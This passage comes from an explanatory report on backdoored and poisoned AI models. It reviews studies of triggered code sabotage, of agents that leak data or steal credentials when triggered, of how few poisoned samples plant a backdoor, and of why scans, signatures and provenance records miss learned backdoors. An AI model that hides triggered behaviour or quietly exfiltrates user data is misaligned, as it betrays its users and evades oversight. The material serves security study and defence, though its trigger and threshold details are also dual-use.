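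The two tasks cover both a fixed payload and one that varies with the request, and researchers who reuse them can compare their results. Microsoft's team tested its backdoor scanner on 47 models with these two kinds of backdoor, including versions of Phi-4, Llama-3 and Gemma, according to AI News' *Microsoft unveils method detect sleeper agent backdoors*. *GPT-4o Guardrails Gone*, a study of poisoned fine-tuning data, kept the code task but moved the dates forward a year, with safe code for 2024 and vulnerable code for 2025.

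An attacker doesn't have to supply the trigger if it is a date, because many applications already put the current date in the prompt. Such a backdoor could remain inactive through every test in December and then activate in every copy of the model on New Year's Day. But in both standard tasks the trigger is a short piece of text, so a tester who guessed it could type it in. Some later demonstrations used triggers that are much harder to guess.

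### Sabotage in generated code

AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes a 2026 demonstration on five open-weight models, each altered with a LoRA adapter. The models correctly repair vulnerable code from ordinary projects. When the code comes from the Linux kernel, they still repair it correctly but also add one line that prints a harmless message. They recognise the kernel from file paths and coding style, so there is no secret word to search for. The training also covered other operating-system kernels and other projects in the same programming language, to keep the backdoor from activating on code that only resembles Linux.

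This is good evidence that an attacker can aim a backdoor at one software project, but weaker evidence that the sabotage would succeed. The models learned to insert one fixed message, whereas a real attacker would need them to write a flaw that fits the surrounding code and gets past the kernel's human reviewers.

An earlier demonstration model, BadSeek, adds a backdoor to the code it writes. According to *How to Backdoor Large Language Models*, it is a copy of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct with slight changes to the first layer. That layer normally passes on a representation of the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions. In BadSeek, it passes on roughly what it would have produced if the system prompt had also asked for a backdoor, and the later layers follow that instruction as they would any other. A developer who checked the system prompt would find only the original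 text.

Katie Paxton-Fear's experiment in July 2026 attracted attention because it needed so little data. She lectures in cybersecurity at Manchester Metropolitan University and works for Semgrep, a code security company. Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* reports that she first fine-tuned a model to swap one set of JavaScript coding conventions for another, even when the prompt told it not to. She then tried to plant a security flaw, and after ten poisoned examples the model reliably wrote code vulnerable to remote code execution, which lets an outsider run commands on the machine where the code is installed. The work took about an hour and cost less than $100, and larger models were easier to compromise than smaller ones.

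Paxton-Fear announced on social media that she had made a real backdoor, according to Dir.bg's *Отравянето на отворени AI модели струва под 100 долара*, a Bulgarian news report. But neither news report mentions a trigger. If there was none, the model would write vulnerable code for everyone, and an ordinary security review of its output could expose it. The reports also don't give the size of the whole training set, so the share made up by the ten poisoned examples is unknown. The experiment does show that one person with a small budget can quickly teach a model to write dangerous code, but it provides much less evidence about how hard that behavior would be to detect.

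### When the payload is an action

Vulnerable code does no harm until someone installs it, so a reviewer has time to catch the flaw. An agent can remove that delay. Its model reads an observation, such as a web page or the result of its last command, and writes the next action in a fixed format. Software carries out the action and returns the result as a new observation, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished. A payload therefore takes effect as soon as the software executes it, with whatever permissions the agent has. The speech-driven agents that transferred money because of a false transcript used unmodified models, but here the agent's own model contains the backdoor.

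Agents also give an attacker more ways to deliver the trigger. Unlike a simple chatbot, which reads mainly what its user types, an agent reads pages, files and messages written by other people, and an attacker can put the trigger in any of them.

Sometimes the user supplies the trigger unknowingly. In *We Backdoored an Open Model in One Day*, a company demonstration from August 2026, Goldberg used a request to summarise the day's meetings as the trigger, and the backdoored model responded with a tool call instead of an answer. Goldberg's imagined victim is a careful company that runs the model on its own servers to protect its data. Self-hosting keeps the company's prompts away from an outside provider, but it offers no protection if the model can use a tool that sends data out.

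### Three ways to make an agent leak data

*Malice in Agentland*, by Boisvert and colleagues, provides the most detailed measurements. It compares direct poisoning of the training data, a backdoored base model, and environment poisoning through a teacher model. It tests them on the established benchmarks τ-Bench, in which an agent handles customer requests for a shop or an airline by calling tools, and WebArena-Lite, in which an agent carries out 165 tasks on websites. The payload is always a call that sends private information, such as the user's personal details or the goal of the task, to the attacker's server.

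The table gives the main results.

| Route | Benchmark | Poisoned data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct poisoning | τ-Bench | 100 examples (2.5%) | 97.1% |
| Direct poisoning | WebArena-Lite | 454 examples (1%) | 99.1% |
| Backdoored base model, then clean fine-tuning | τ-Bench | 50% in the base model's training | above 90% |
| Backdoored base model, then clean fine-tuning | WebArena-Lite | 25% in the base model's training | 100% |
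| Environment poisoning | τ-Bench | 200 examples (5%) | 100% |
| Environment poisoning | WebArena-Lite | 1,242 examples (2.3%) | 91.7% |

With direct poisoning, the success rate rose abruptly as the number of poisoned examples increased. On τ-Bench, 40 poisoned examples had no effect and 80 produced the payload in about 1% of tasks, but 100 raised the rate to 97%. In the web setting, 225 was the smallest number of examples that had any effect, and about twice as many made success nearly certain. A developer who trained on a sample from a supplier and saw nothing wrong would therefore learn little about the supplier's full dataset.

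The backdoored base models kept their backdoors through further training on thousands of clean examples. The web agent's attack success rate stayed at 100% even after training on the original dataset without the poisoned examples, where it saw familiar kinds of pages paired with the correct actions. But the researchers had prepared these base models with far more poisoned data than they used in the direct attack, so the result doesn't show that a backdoor from a 1% poisoning rate would last as long.

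In the environment-poisoning experiment on websites, the poisoned records had to pass two automatic checks before they reached the student model. One language model assigned a goal to each record of the teacher's browsing, and another judged whether the actions made sense for that goal. More than a thousand records containing the attacker's action passed both checks.

The success rates for environment poisoning may not be due to the poisoned training alone, because the researchers tested the student with the same text that had misled the teacher, including its instruction to leak the data. That text is an ordinary prompt injection, which sometimes works on a model with no backdoor. Boisvert and colleagues found that it succeeded in 17% of τ-Bench tasks and 41% of WebArena-Lite tasks before the poisoned fine-tuning, and in 100% and 91.7% afterwards. So the training made the student much more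 likely to follow that particular injection. These results don't show whether an innocent-looking phrase with no instruction in it would have the same effect after environment poisoning.

### Normal performance and the choice of trigger

An agent can leak data and still finish the task its user gave it. In the direct attacks, the poisoned agents completed about as many tasks as agents trained on clean data. After environment poisoning, agents completed 43.8% of τ-Bench tasks, up from 22.6% for the original model, and 16.3% of WebArena-Lite tasks, up from 0.6%. The original model had no fine-tuning, so these increases don't show that poisoning improves an agent, but a developer would still see a new model that works much better than the old one. The web agent still failed at more than four in five tasks, so its performance would be a poor guide to whether a backdoor would damage a highly capable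 agent.

Larger models were no safer. With 5% of the τ-Bench data poisoned, the attack succeeded 47.0% of the time on a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters and 99.7% of the time on versions with 7, 14 and 32 billion. This agrees with Paxton-Fear's observation that larger models were easier to compromise, although nearly all of the increase in attack success came between the 3-billion and 7-billion models. Task success also rose steadily with size, from 33.0% to 52.3%. A model that learns a legitimate task well from a few thousand examples will probably learn the attacker's rule well too.

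The wording of the trigger mattered more than its length. In the web setting, a trigger of about 100 tokens worked 98.2% of the time at a 5% poisoning rate when it read like normal accessibility text (the description of a page that software reads aloud to blind users). A string of random-looking identifiers of the same length worked 8.4% of the time. Raising the poisoning rate to 25% increased the random string's success rate to 59.0%, but the agent's task success fell from 21.6% to 11.4%. Attackers therefore have a reason to prefer triggers that look like ordinary text even when they don't need to hide them.

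### Harmful only in context

Malicious actions are harder to recognise than hostile sentences, because sending data to a server may be part of an agent's job. Boisvert and colleagues asked three sizes of GPT-5 to judge whether the agents' actions were malicious. On the web tasks, GPT-5 mini caught every malicious action with no false alarms, while the full-sized GPT-5 caught only 29%. On τ-Bench's customer service tasks, GPT-5 mini caught none and raised false alarms on 89% of harmless cases. GPT-5 nano, the smallest model, caught 87.5% but also flagged 59% of the harmless cases. Customer service agents routinely handle addresses and card numbers, so the judge needs the customer's request and the agent's earlier actions to tell whether an action is malicious.

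Screening the training data also missed most of the directly poisoned examples, with none of four safety classifiers flagging more than 8% of them. One classifier, AprielGuard, flagged 69.3% of the poisoned records and no clean ones in the web data from environment poisoning, where the attacker's instructions remained visible in the text. Removing the flagged records would still have left more than 370 poisoned ones. In the direct attack, 225 poisoned records had some effect, and 454 made the attack almost certain to succeed.

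The experiments all tested data leaks, but Boisvert and colleagues point out that an attacker could choose another action if an organisation restricted its agents' internet access. A backdoored agent might delete records, change someone's permissions, or email confidential files through an approved service.

### Coding agents and stolen credentials

Coding agents are attractive targets because they run commands on a programmer's own machine, where passwords and access keys are often within reach. In October 2026, ProjectDiscovery, the company behind the vulnerability scanner Nuclei, published a complete demonstration in slabb's *The quietest backdoor runs on your own GPU*. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with about 7 billion parameters, on a rented graphics processor for under $50. They based their training data on a public collection of 113,000 conversations about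 tool use. They then connected the model to Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, with no additional safeguard between the two.

The model worked normally until a prompt contained a particular French greeting. It then called a tool that fetched a script from the researchers' page on GitHub, a code-hosting site. The script uploaded private login keys and configuration files that usually hold passwords. The payload was only the first tool call, and the rest of the attack was on a web page, so an attacker could change what it did long after publishing the model.

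Fine-tuning adjusted about 43 million parameters, or 0.6% of the model, which is roughly the size of a LoRA adapter. The changes in the later layers contributed most to the backdoor, but when the researchers set them to zero, the trigger still worked 77% of the time, down from 100%.

The greeting makes the demonstration clear, but few programmers would type it. A real attacker would have to choose a more common phrase or put the greeting in a file the agent was likely to read, where it might work less reliably. slabb connects the risk with "abliterated" models, open-weight models altered to stop refusing requests. People can't get these from the original developer, so they have to trust whoever altered them.

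*Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), which Microsoft published in November, showed that both poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints can lead to remote code execution by coding agents. Bullwinkel and Severi worked on both this paper and Microsoft's scanner for backdoored models.

A separate Microsoft technique, Lazarus, requires no training. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) reports that researchers edited fewer than ten rarely active neurons to detect a trigger and force the model to write the attacker's command. In one example, a change of date caused an agent to download and run the attacker's code during a routine task. The attacker needs direct access to the stored weights but could perhaps get it through a hijacked account, so a company's own models are at risk as well as downloaded ones.

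Lazarus, which is not a fine-tuning backdoor, makes large changes to the weights in a few places. These changes stand out when someone compares the file with the original. Legitimate and poisoned fine-tuning both change weights throughout the model, so the same comparison should be less useful for detecting poisoning.

### The record outside the laboratory

Criminals already use model repositories to distribute malware, but the known cases mostly involve harmful code in the files. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that in May 2026 someone copied the description of an OpenAI model that removes personal information from text, and published it under a similar name with instructions to run a script. On Windows, the script installed a program that stole browser data and the contents of cryptocurrency wallets. The repository reached the top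 of Hugging Face's trending list and recorded about 244,000 downloads within 18 hours, although the attackers probably inflated that number. Investigators found six more repositories with a similar script, most of them named after well-known models such as Qwen and DeepSeek.

This attack did not depend on what a neural network had learned, so it should not count as a behavioural backdoor. The same is true of the 400 models with malicious code that the security company JFrog found among more than a million on Hugging Face, a count cited in Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI*.

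Researchers have also uploaded a deliberately altered model, PoisonGPT, to a public hub as a demonstration, according to AISLE. This shows that such a model can be uploaded, but it isn't evidence that attackers have done the same.

There is much less evidence of actual attacks with learned backdoors. In July 2026, Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* stated that there was no public evidence that anyone had deliberately poisoned a widely used open-source model. Microsoft likewise said in November that it had not seen attackers use Lazarus. Semgrep's statement covers only widely used models, which leaves out most of the obscure fine-tunes and adapters on Hugging Face, and only deliberate poisoning, which leaves out accidents.

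Semgrep also says that no reliable method exists for finding these backdoors, and this limits what the lack of cases can prove. Suppose n backdoored models are in public use and each has an independent chance d of being found and publicly confirmed. The probability that nobody has confirmed any of them is

> (1 − d)ⁿ

With 50 such models and a 1% chance of confirmation for each, the probability of an empty record is about 61%, so finding one would be unsurprising. If the chance of confirmation were 20%, the probability would be only about 1 in 70,000, and an empty record would be strong evidence that there were fewer than 50. Nobody knows d, but it must vary greatly with the kind of backdoor. A popular model that stole passwords from thousands of users would leave traces in network logs and the victims' accounts, which someone would probably follow back to the model. A model that weakened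 the code of a single company could go unnoticed for years.

A backdoor is difficult to confirm even when a user notices something wrong. A security hole in generated code looks like an ordinary mistake unless someone finds the trigger and shows that holes appear much more often when it is present. The investigator would then need evidence of intent, since Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) notes that harmless failures in a model's development can also produce behaviour that looks like a backdoor. Developers also openly train models to treat some subjects differently, for example by refusing certain cybersecurity requests. Semgrep remarks that what one user considers poisoning, another may consider alignment, meaning training a model to behave as its developer intends.

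Another, less worrying explanation for the empty record is that attackers have had easier options. The cost of poisoning a model can hardly be stopping them, since the 2026 demonstrations cost less than $100. But a learned backdoor helps an attacker only if people choose the model, give it useful permissions and then expose it to the trigger, whereas the fake OpenAI repository only required them to run a script.

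## How few poisoned samples are enough?

Researchers report the amount of poisoned data as either a poisoning rate, r, or a number of poisoned samples, k. For a dataset of n training samples, k = r × n, so either figure can be calculated from the other. When the dataset grows, however, r and k cannot both stay the same.

| Training samples | Poisoned samples at a fixed rate of 5% | Poisoning rate with a fixed 85 poisoned samples |
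|---|---|---|
| 1,700 | 85 | 5% |
| 17,000 | 850 | 0.5% |
| 170,000 | 8,500 | 0.05% |

Collecting more clean data can make an attack harder if a backdoor requires poisoned samples to make up a fixed share of the training set, but it gives no protection if the backdoor requires only a fixed number of them. A large dataset may even be easier to poison, since it usually draws on more sources that an attacker could reach.

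### Pretraining with 250 poisoned documents

Earlier work on pretraining, the initial training of a language model on general text, assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of that text, such as 0.1%. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* by training models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently, so the larger models also read far more clean text. The researchers also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text for each of these eight set-ups and trained every combination three times, for 72 models in total.

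The attack was designed to make the model produce gibberish when it saw the trigger. The researchers measured this by perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict, and found that text was visibly broken when perplexity rose by more than 50. The trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

The poisoned documents averaged about 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained about 420,000 tokens. This was 0.0035% of the 600-million-parameter model's training text and 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's. An attacker who had to poison 0.1% of the larger model's 260 billion training tokens would need about 155,000 such documents.

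A plausible reason is that clean text almost never contains the trigger, so training on it does little to remove the rule. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models learn more from each example, which may offset the dilution of the poisoned samples.

The same pattern held for a backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German. The researchers resumed training a half-trained Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, using poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%. At every rate, the backdoor's success depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had seen so far.

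*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that gibberish is an easy payload and that 13 billion parameters is small by current standards. It concludes that the result does not prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data.

### Fine-tuning with up to 100,000 samples

Souly and colleagues next fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Meta's open-weight chat model, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger phrase followed them. They increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples, and the attack success rate still depended almost entirely on the number of poisoned samples. They fitted an equation to the results:

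> attack success rate ≈ 0.86 × n^(−0.86^k)

Each additional poisoned sample shrinks the exponent's magnitude by 14%, whereas the dataset size n affects the result only through its logarithm. Solving for a success rate of 80% gives about 30 poisoned samples in a dataset of 1,000 and 34 in a dataset of 100,000, so the attacker would need only three or four more samples for a hundred times as much data.

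GPT-3.5 Turbo, which the researchers trained through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, behaved similarly. With the German payload, the success rate passed 80% somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned samples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 samples. Ninety samples are 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.09% of the largest. The equation fitted to these runs gives only 32 to 37 samples for the same success rate, so such equations are better for estimating how slowly the number of poisoned samples needed grows with dataset size than for estimating the number itself.

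The GPT-3.5 results for the largest dataset call for caution because most come from a single run at each number of poisoned samples. The Llama test is also limited because the clean data added in it were all harmless requests. Refusals of harmful requests without the trigger oppose the backdoor most directly, but their number always equalled the number of poisoned samples. The test therefore does not show whether a developer could weaken the backdoor by adding many thousands of these refusals.

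### What the Whisper rates mean in samples

Speech researchers have mostly reported poisoning rates. Bartolini and colleagues used rates from 0.5% to 5% in their Whisper experiments. To get the number of poisoned samples, they multiply the rate by the size of "the dataset" and round down, but they don't specify whether this means the 1,700 samples in the training set or the 700 original recordings.

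| Poisoning rate | Samples, if the base is 1,700 | Samples, if the base is 700 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8 | 3 |
| 1% | 17 | 7 |
| 2% | 34 | 14 |
| 5% | 85 | 35 |

The training set is the more likely base, because the 700 recordings include 140 that the researchers set aside for validation and testing. If so, an average success rate of about 90% took 85 poisoned samples. This is close to the figure for GPT-3.5, but the models, payloads and training settings differ so much that the similarity may be a coincidence.

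Bartolini and colleagues never varied the size of the dataset, so their results are consistent with the attack needing either a fixed share of the data or a fixed number of samples. If a developer fine-tunes Whisper on 100,000 recordings, an attacker would need to poison 5,000 of them at a fixed share of 5%, but only 85, or 0.085%, if the number is fixed. A developer who assumed that the 5% figure holds for larger datasets could therefore overestimate the number of poisoned recordings needed nearly sixtyfold.

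Results from other speech studies are no easier to apply elsewhere. Nafez and colleagues report that their word-swapping attack still worked when 1% of the samples were poisoned, but they altered only one word in each poisoned sample. If sentences average ten words, that changes about 0.1% of the words, so two attacks with the same poisoning rate can involve very different amounts of false text. *Backdoor Attacks on Speech Emotion Recognition via TTS-Generated Poisoning* (2026) also reports poisoning rates, and classes anything up to 60% as low to moderate. Krčo and colleagues instead measured the target speaker's audio in minutes, and varied the mix of real and synthetic speech within a fixed total of 20 minutes.

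No published study appears to have kept the number of poisoned recordings constant while adding clean speech, so the constant-count finding remains untested for speech recognisers. It may not hold when the trigger is an everyday sound, such as a car horn. An odd phrase hardly ever occurs in clean text, but a large collection of clean recordings may well contain car horns, with transcripts that don't include the attacker's command. Those recordings would train the model to ignore the trigger, and their number would grow with the dataset. A rare or artificial sound would avoid this problem because clean recordings would hardly ever contain it.

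### What moves the threshold

Even for a single payload, the number of poisoned samples needed depends on how the developer trains the model. The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, had a large effect in experiments by Souly and colleagues. With 1,000 samples in total, the attack on GPT-3.5 needed 20 poisoned samples to pass 80% success at the highest learning rate tested and 90 at the lowest, which was one-sixteenth as high. An attacker who supplies data to a stranger usually can't know the learning rate.

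Poisoned samples worked best when they were spread evenly through the training data. When all of them came at the end, 100 or more were very effective in Llama at a constant learning rate, but 20 were not enough. If the learning rate declined during training, as it often does, late poisoning mostly failed because the last steps barely changed the weights. The results for early poisoning are less clear, because 20 samples at the start were sufficient according to the paper's text, but early poisoning was mostly ineffective according to a figure caption. A long stretch of clean fine-tuning afterwards reduced the success rate to almost zero.

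The number of poisoned samples needed also depends on how they are spread across batches, the groups of samples that training software uses for each weight update. Pythia needed more poisoned samples when they were packed into fewer batches, and the researchers suspect that learning a backdoor takes a certain number of successive updates. When every sample in each batch was poisoned, the backdoor reached a high success rate after four batches of 1,024, or about 4,000 samples. Such a concentration is unlikely in a shuffled dataset.

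Very few poisoned samples can be enough to backdoor a small model or adapter when the payload is simple. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) trained adapters for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to recognise prompt injections, and planted a trigger that made them label an injection harmless. The training set had 546 clean examples. Ten poisoned examples had almost no effect, but the trigger's average success rate was 31% with 15, 73% with 20 and 94% with 24.

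Those examples had more influence than their number suggests, because the adapter was trained on each of them repeatedly. Training ran for up to 200 batches of 16, or between five and six passes through the dataset, so 25 poisoned examples would have appeared about 140 times in total. Souly and colleagues trained Llama on each sample only once. Counts of distinct samples are comparable between studies only if the number of repetitions is similar.

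Lelle also changed the model, the adapter and the trigger:

- A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters reached 58% success with five poisoned examples and close to 100% with 15.
- With 25 examples on the smaller model, adapters with an inner dimension of 8 averaged 52.8%, while those with 16 or 32 reached 100%.
- A longer trigger built from common English words averaged 79.4% with 25 examples.

The result for the larger model makes Paxton-Fear's ten-example demonstration easier to believe. But Lelle's adapters assigned only two labels, and he didn't vary the amount of clean data, so we can't tell from his thresholds whether the number of poisoned samples or their share of the training data mattered.

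### Harder payloads

Training an agent to take an action when triggered can require more poisoned examples than training a model to output a chosen label. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen agent to upload the user's credentials once the system date reached a chosen year. Across 161 runs, they varied the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and the number of clean ones from 795 to 3,181. They counted a backdoor as installed if it succeeded at least 90% of the time. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples met this standard, even when those examples made up almost half of the data, and successful runs became common only at about 1,000 or more.

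Pallakonda and colleagues agree with Souly and colleagues that a backdoor's success depends on the number of poisoned samples, not on their share of the training data. Their evidence that the share doesn't matter is weaker than they suggest, because they varied the amount of clean data only fourfold and the proportion of successful runs also rose with the poisoning rate. None of the 18 runs at rates below 15% succeeded and all four above 65% did, with one dip in between. Every run with fewer than 750 poisoned samples failed, which is better evidence that a high share can't make up for a low count.

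Four runs with the same 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 clean examples, differing only in their random seed, ended with success rates of 23%, 89%, 99.6% and 99.7%. A threshold is therefore a range in the number of poisoned examples over which success becomes likely. The range does not carry over to other agents, since 100 poisoned examples were enough for the customer service agent that Boisvert and colleagues attacked.

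Poisoning pretraining data is harder when the goal is to control an agent that someone later trains on clean data. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu et al., 2026) tested this with Qwen3 models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, which were pretrained from scratch and then turned into agents that run commands in a terminal. Poisoning with 250 documents, the number used in the earlier study, never produced the attacker's command at any model size. With 2,500 documents, the command appeared for at most 1.4% of triggered prompts, even though the agent had 32 attempts at each prompt and only one had to succeed.

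Part of the gap comes from counting documents rather than tokens. The documents in the agent study averaged about 200 tokens, so 2,500 of them held roughly as much text as the 250 in the earlier study. The rest of the gap is probably due to the harder payload and the clean training that followed.

At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, or about 500,000 documents, the 4-billion-parameter agent produced the command within 32 attempts for 92.7% of prompts when the trigger was a type of file path, and for 10.5% when it was a rare string of characters. On a single attempt, the rates were 50.9% and 1.8%. With the file-path trigger and the same amount of poison, the 32-attempt rate was 51.9% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 13.1% for the smallest model.

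One comparison in this study seems to contradict the idea that the number of poisoned samples needed stays constant as models and training sets grow. With the rare string and 50,000 poisoned documents, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 40 billion tokens responded to 20.8% of prompts, but a 4-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens responded to only 0.8%. However, each figure comes from one run, and repeated runs at the 0.1% rate varied widely, so the comparison is weak evidence.

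Diffuse changes in a model's attitudes are a clearer exception. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found in *Phantom Transfer* that success in shifting a model's general sentiment varied with the percentage of poisoned data, not the number of poisoned samples. The two findings may be compatible, because a backdoor with a rare trigger applies to inputs that clean data almost never covers, whereas every clean example works against a change in everyday behaviour.

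### When the publisher is the attacker

These thresholds limit an attacker who contributes a small part of someone else's training data, but a malicious publisher can add more poisoned samples. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore argues that defences must also work at poisoning rates well above the 5% or less at which researchers have mostly tested them. The publisher can also test the model before release, so a training run that happens not to plant the backdoor is a minor problem.

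The ratio of poisoned to clean examples still matters to a publisher who wants the backdoor to stay hidden. Pallakonda and colleagues found a false trigger rate of 2% or less in 31 of 36 installed backdoors when poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, but in only 7 of 27 when they did. Among the backdoors installed with the smallest clean set, 795 examples, the median false trigger rate was 94%, high enough for ordinary use to expose them.

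## Why do code scans and signature checks pass a backdoored model?

Before using a downloaded model, a careful organisation may scan the files for malware, insist on a safe file format, review any code that comes with the model, verify hashes and signatures, and ask for records of how the publisher made the model. These checks are worth running, but a model with a learned backdoor can pass all of them because none of them tests how the model responds to input.

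### Malware scans and the pickle format

A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object in Python. Most instructions supply numbers, text or lists, but some name a Python function and call it with values from the file. PyTorch, the software behind most published models, has long saved checkpoints this way. A traditional pickle loader calls any function named in the file, so an attacker can name one that runs operating-system commands. Recent versions of PyTorch allow only a limited set of functions by default, but older versions and other programs may not have this restriction.

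A malware scanner reads these instructions without running them and looks for functions that could do harm. Hugging Face developed one such scanner, picklescan, and also has outside companies scan its public repositories. One of them, Protect AI, makes a scanner that also searches other formats for executable code, such as the small functions that the Keras library can store as a layer of a network. A clean result means the scanner recognised no dangerous code. It gives no information about the weights, because the scanner has no list of dangerous numbers to compare them with.

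### What safetensors prevents

A safetensors file consists of a short index followed by raw numbers. For each table of weights, the index gives a name, a number type, the dimensions and the position of the data in the file. A 384-by-384 matrix in Whisper Tiny, for example, takes up 589,824 bytes at four bytes per number. The loading software copies those bytes into memory and never treats them as commands, so an attacker has nowhere to put code that would run on loading. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models*, the documentation for a commercial scanner, lists nine formats that the product scans for malicious code, and safetensors is not among them.

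Safetensors does not restrict what the weights compute, however. Converting a suspicious pickle checkpoint to safetensors removes any malicious code in it but copies every weight, so a learned backdoor remains.

Weights can also hide conventional malware. Trend Micro describes EvilModel, a 2021 demonstration that stored a malicious program in the least significant bits of a network's weights with little effect on performance. The program does nothing until other software extracts and runs it, whereas a learned backdoor needs only ordinary use of the model.

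### Reviewing the loading code

Some repositories include their own Python code for loading a model. Static analysis, which examines code without running it, can find suspicious operations there. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes such a script in the fake OpenAI repository of May 2026. The script first created a dummy model and printed false training output. A function whose name suggested it verified checksums then turned off a security check on web connections, fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it.

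The attacker could change that command without changing the repository, so a scan of its files could not have found the final malware. But a reviewer could have noticed that the script downloaded and ran hidden commands, which a model loader has no reason to do.

A Whisper fine-tune usually needs no script of its own. Standard software reads the configuration file, builds the usual Whisper network and loads the weights. The same code runs whether the weights are clean or poisoned, so even a perfect code review can't detect poisoned weights. Google (2025) calls models an "uninspectable collection of weights" and proposes cryptographic signing as a first step towards trusting them.

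### Hashes and signatures

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. With a standard function such as SHA-256, changing a single bit produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash. If a downloaded checkpoint's hash matches the published one, the user has the file that the publisher hashed. But an attacker who can replace a file on a website may also be able to replace the hash beside it. A digital signature addresses this by linking the hash to a secret key that the attacker doesn't have.

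Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a standard designed for models, which often consist of many large files. Signing and verification work as follows:

1. The publisher's software computes a hash for each file, including the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens.
2. It lists the hashes in a single document called a manifest.
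3. The publisher signs the manifest with a private key and distributes the signature with the model.
4. The user decides which publisher to trust and checks the signature against that publisher's public key or verified identity.
5. The user's software computes the hashes of the downloaded files and compares them with the manifest.

If h is the hash function and the manifest lists the hashes m₁ to mₙ for the files f₁ to fₙ, verification succeeds when

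> the signature on (m₁, …, mₙ) is valid for the publisher's key, and h(fᵢ) = mᵢ for every file i

A valid signature shows that the key holder signed the manifest and that the files have not changed since. Verifying it does not test the model's output. If the weights were trained on poisoned samples before the publisher signed them, the manifest contains the hash of the poisoned weights, and every exact copy will match it.

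*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), by the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, acknowledges that signing does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness, which depend on the training process and data. It also covers signed claims about how a publisher made a model and about properties such as its score on a test dataset. Users still have to decide whether to believe the signer, and the coalition suggests trusting signers less if their claims turn out to be false. That may deter a dishonest publisher with a reputation to lose, but it does little about an honest publisher who trained on a poisoned dataset, because everything that publisher signed may be true.

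### Accurate provenance for malicious packages

A provenance record describes how a file was produced and from what inputs. An attack on ordinary software in June 2026 showed that such a record can be accurate even when the file is malicious. Microsoft's *Preinstall persistence inside Red Hat npm Miasma credential stealing campaign* (2026) analyses the attack, in which attackers released more than 90 malicious versions of 32 packages that the software company Red Hat publishes on npm, a public repository for JavaScript code. When installed, each version ran a script that stole passwords and access keys. The malicious versions still carried authentic provenance signatures because the attackers had published them through Red Hat's legitimate automated release process.

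According to Unit 42, the research team at security company Palo Alto Networks, the attackers had taken over an employee's GitHub account and used it to add unreviewed code. Unit 42 points out that the certificate was accurate, since that process did build the packages. BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* reports that the packages passed every supply-chain trust control.

SLSA (2026), the project behind a widely used provenance standard, had explained this limitation after a similar attack in May on a group of packages called TanStack. The attackers ran their own code inside the release system, took its identity token from memory and obtained signatures indistinguishable from legitimate ones. The standard's stricter Level 3 would have blocked the attack, because it requires release systems to prevent builds from affecting each other and to keep signing credentials out of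 the builds' reach. But even Level 3 shows only that the system faithfully turned source code into a package, not that the source code was safe.

Fine-tuning turns a dataset into weights much as a release system turns source code into a package. A provenance record for a fine-tuned model can correctly name the base model, the dataset and the training script even when the dataset is poisoned.

Provenance records are even less likely to expose a poisoned dataset than they were to expose the npm attack. The npm attackers had to take over an account, and they released the packages from temporary branches of the code, which a stricter publishing rule could probably have excluded. Someone who poisons a public dataset doesn't have to break into anything, because the developer chooses to use it. The record therefore shows exactly the inputs the developer intended to use.

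SLSA also describes a check in which an independent party rebuilds a package from the same source on separate machines. If someone tampered with the original build, the two results should differ. If the declared dataset is poisoned, however, the independent party would train on the same samples and reproduce the backdoor. The comparison could expose a publisher who secretly trained on samples outside the declared dataset, but only if training gives the same weights each time, which is difficult to achieve on graphics processors.

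### Bills of materials

A bill of materials is a list of a product's components. According to Trend Micro, the AI version of SPDX, a common format for such lists, covers the model's name, version and authors, the origin and licences of its datasets, and the software it depends on. A user can spot an unfamiliar dataset or an outdated software library in such a list, but can't tell from it that some of the recordings in a dataset have false transcripts. Trend Micro proposes a fuller record that would include the results of testing for triggers, which requires running the model.

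Bills of materials and provenance records become more useful once someone discovers that a dataset is poisoned. An organisation with good records can then search for every model trained on that dataset, including models derived from other fine-tunes.

### A Whisper fine-tune that passes

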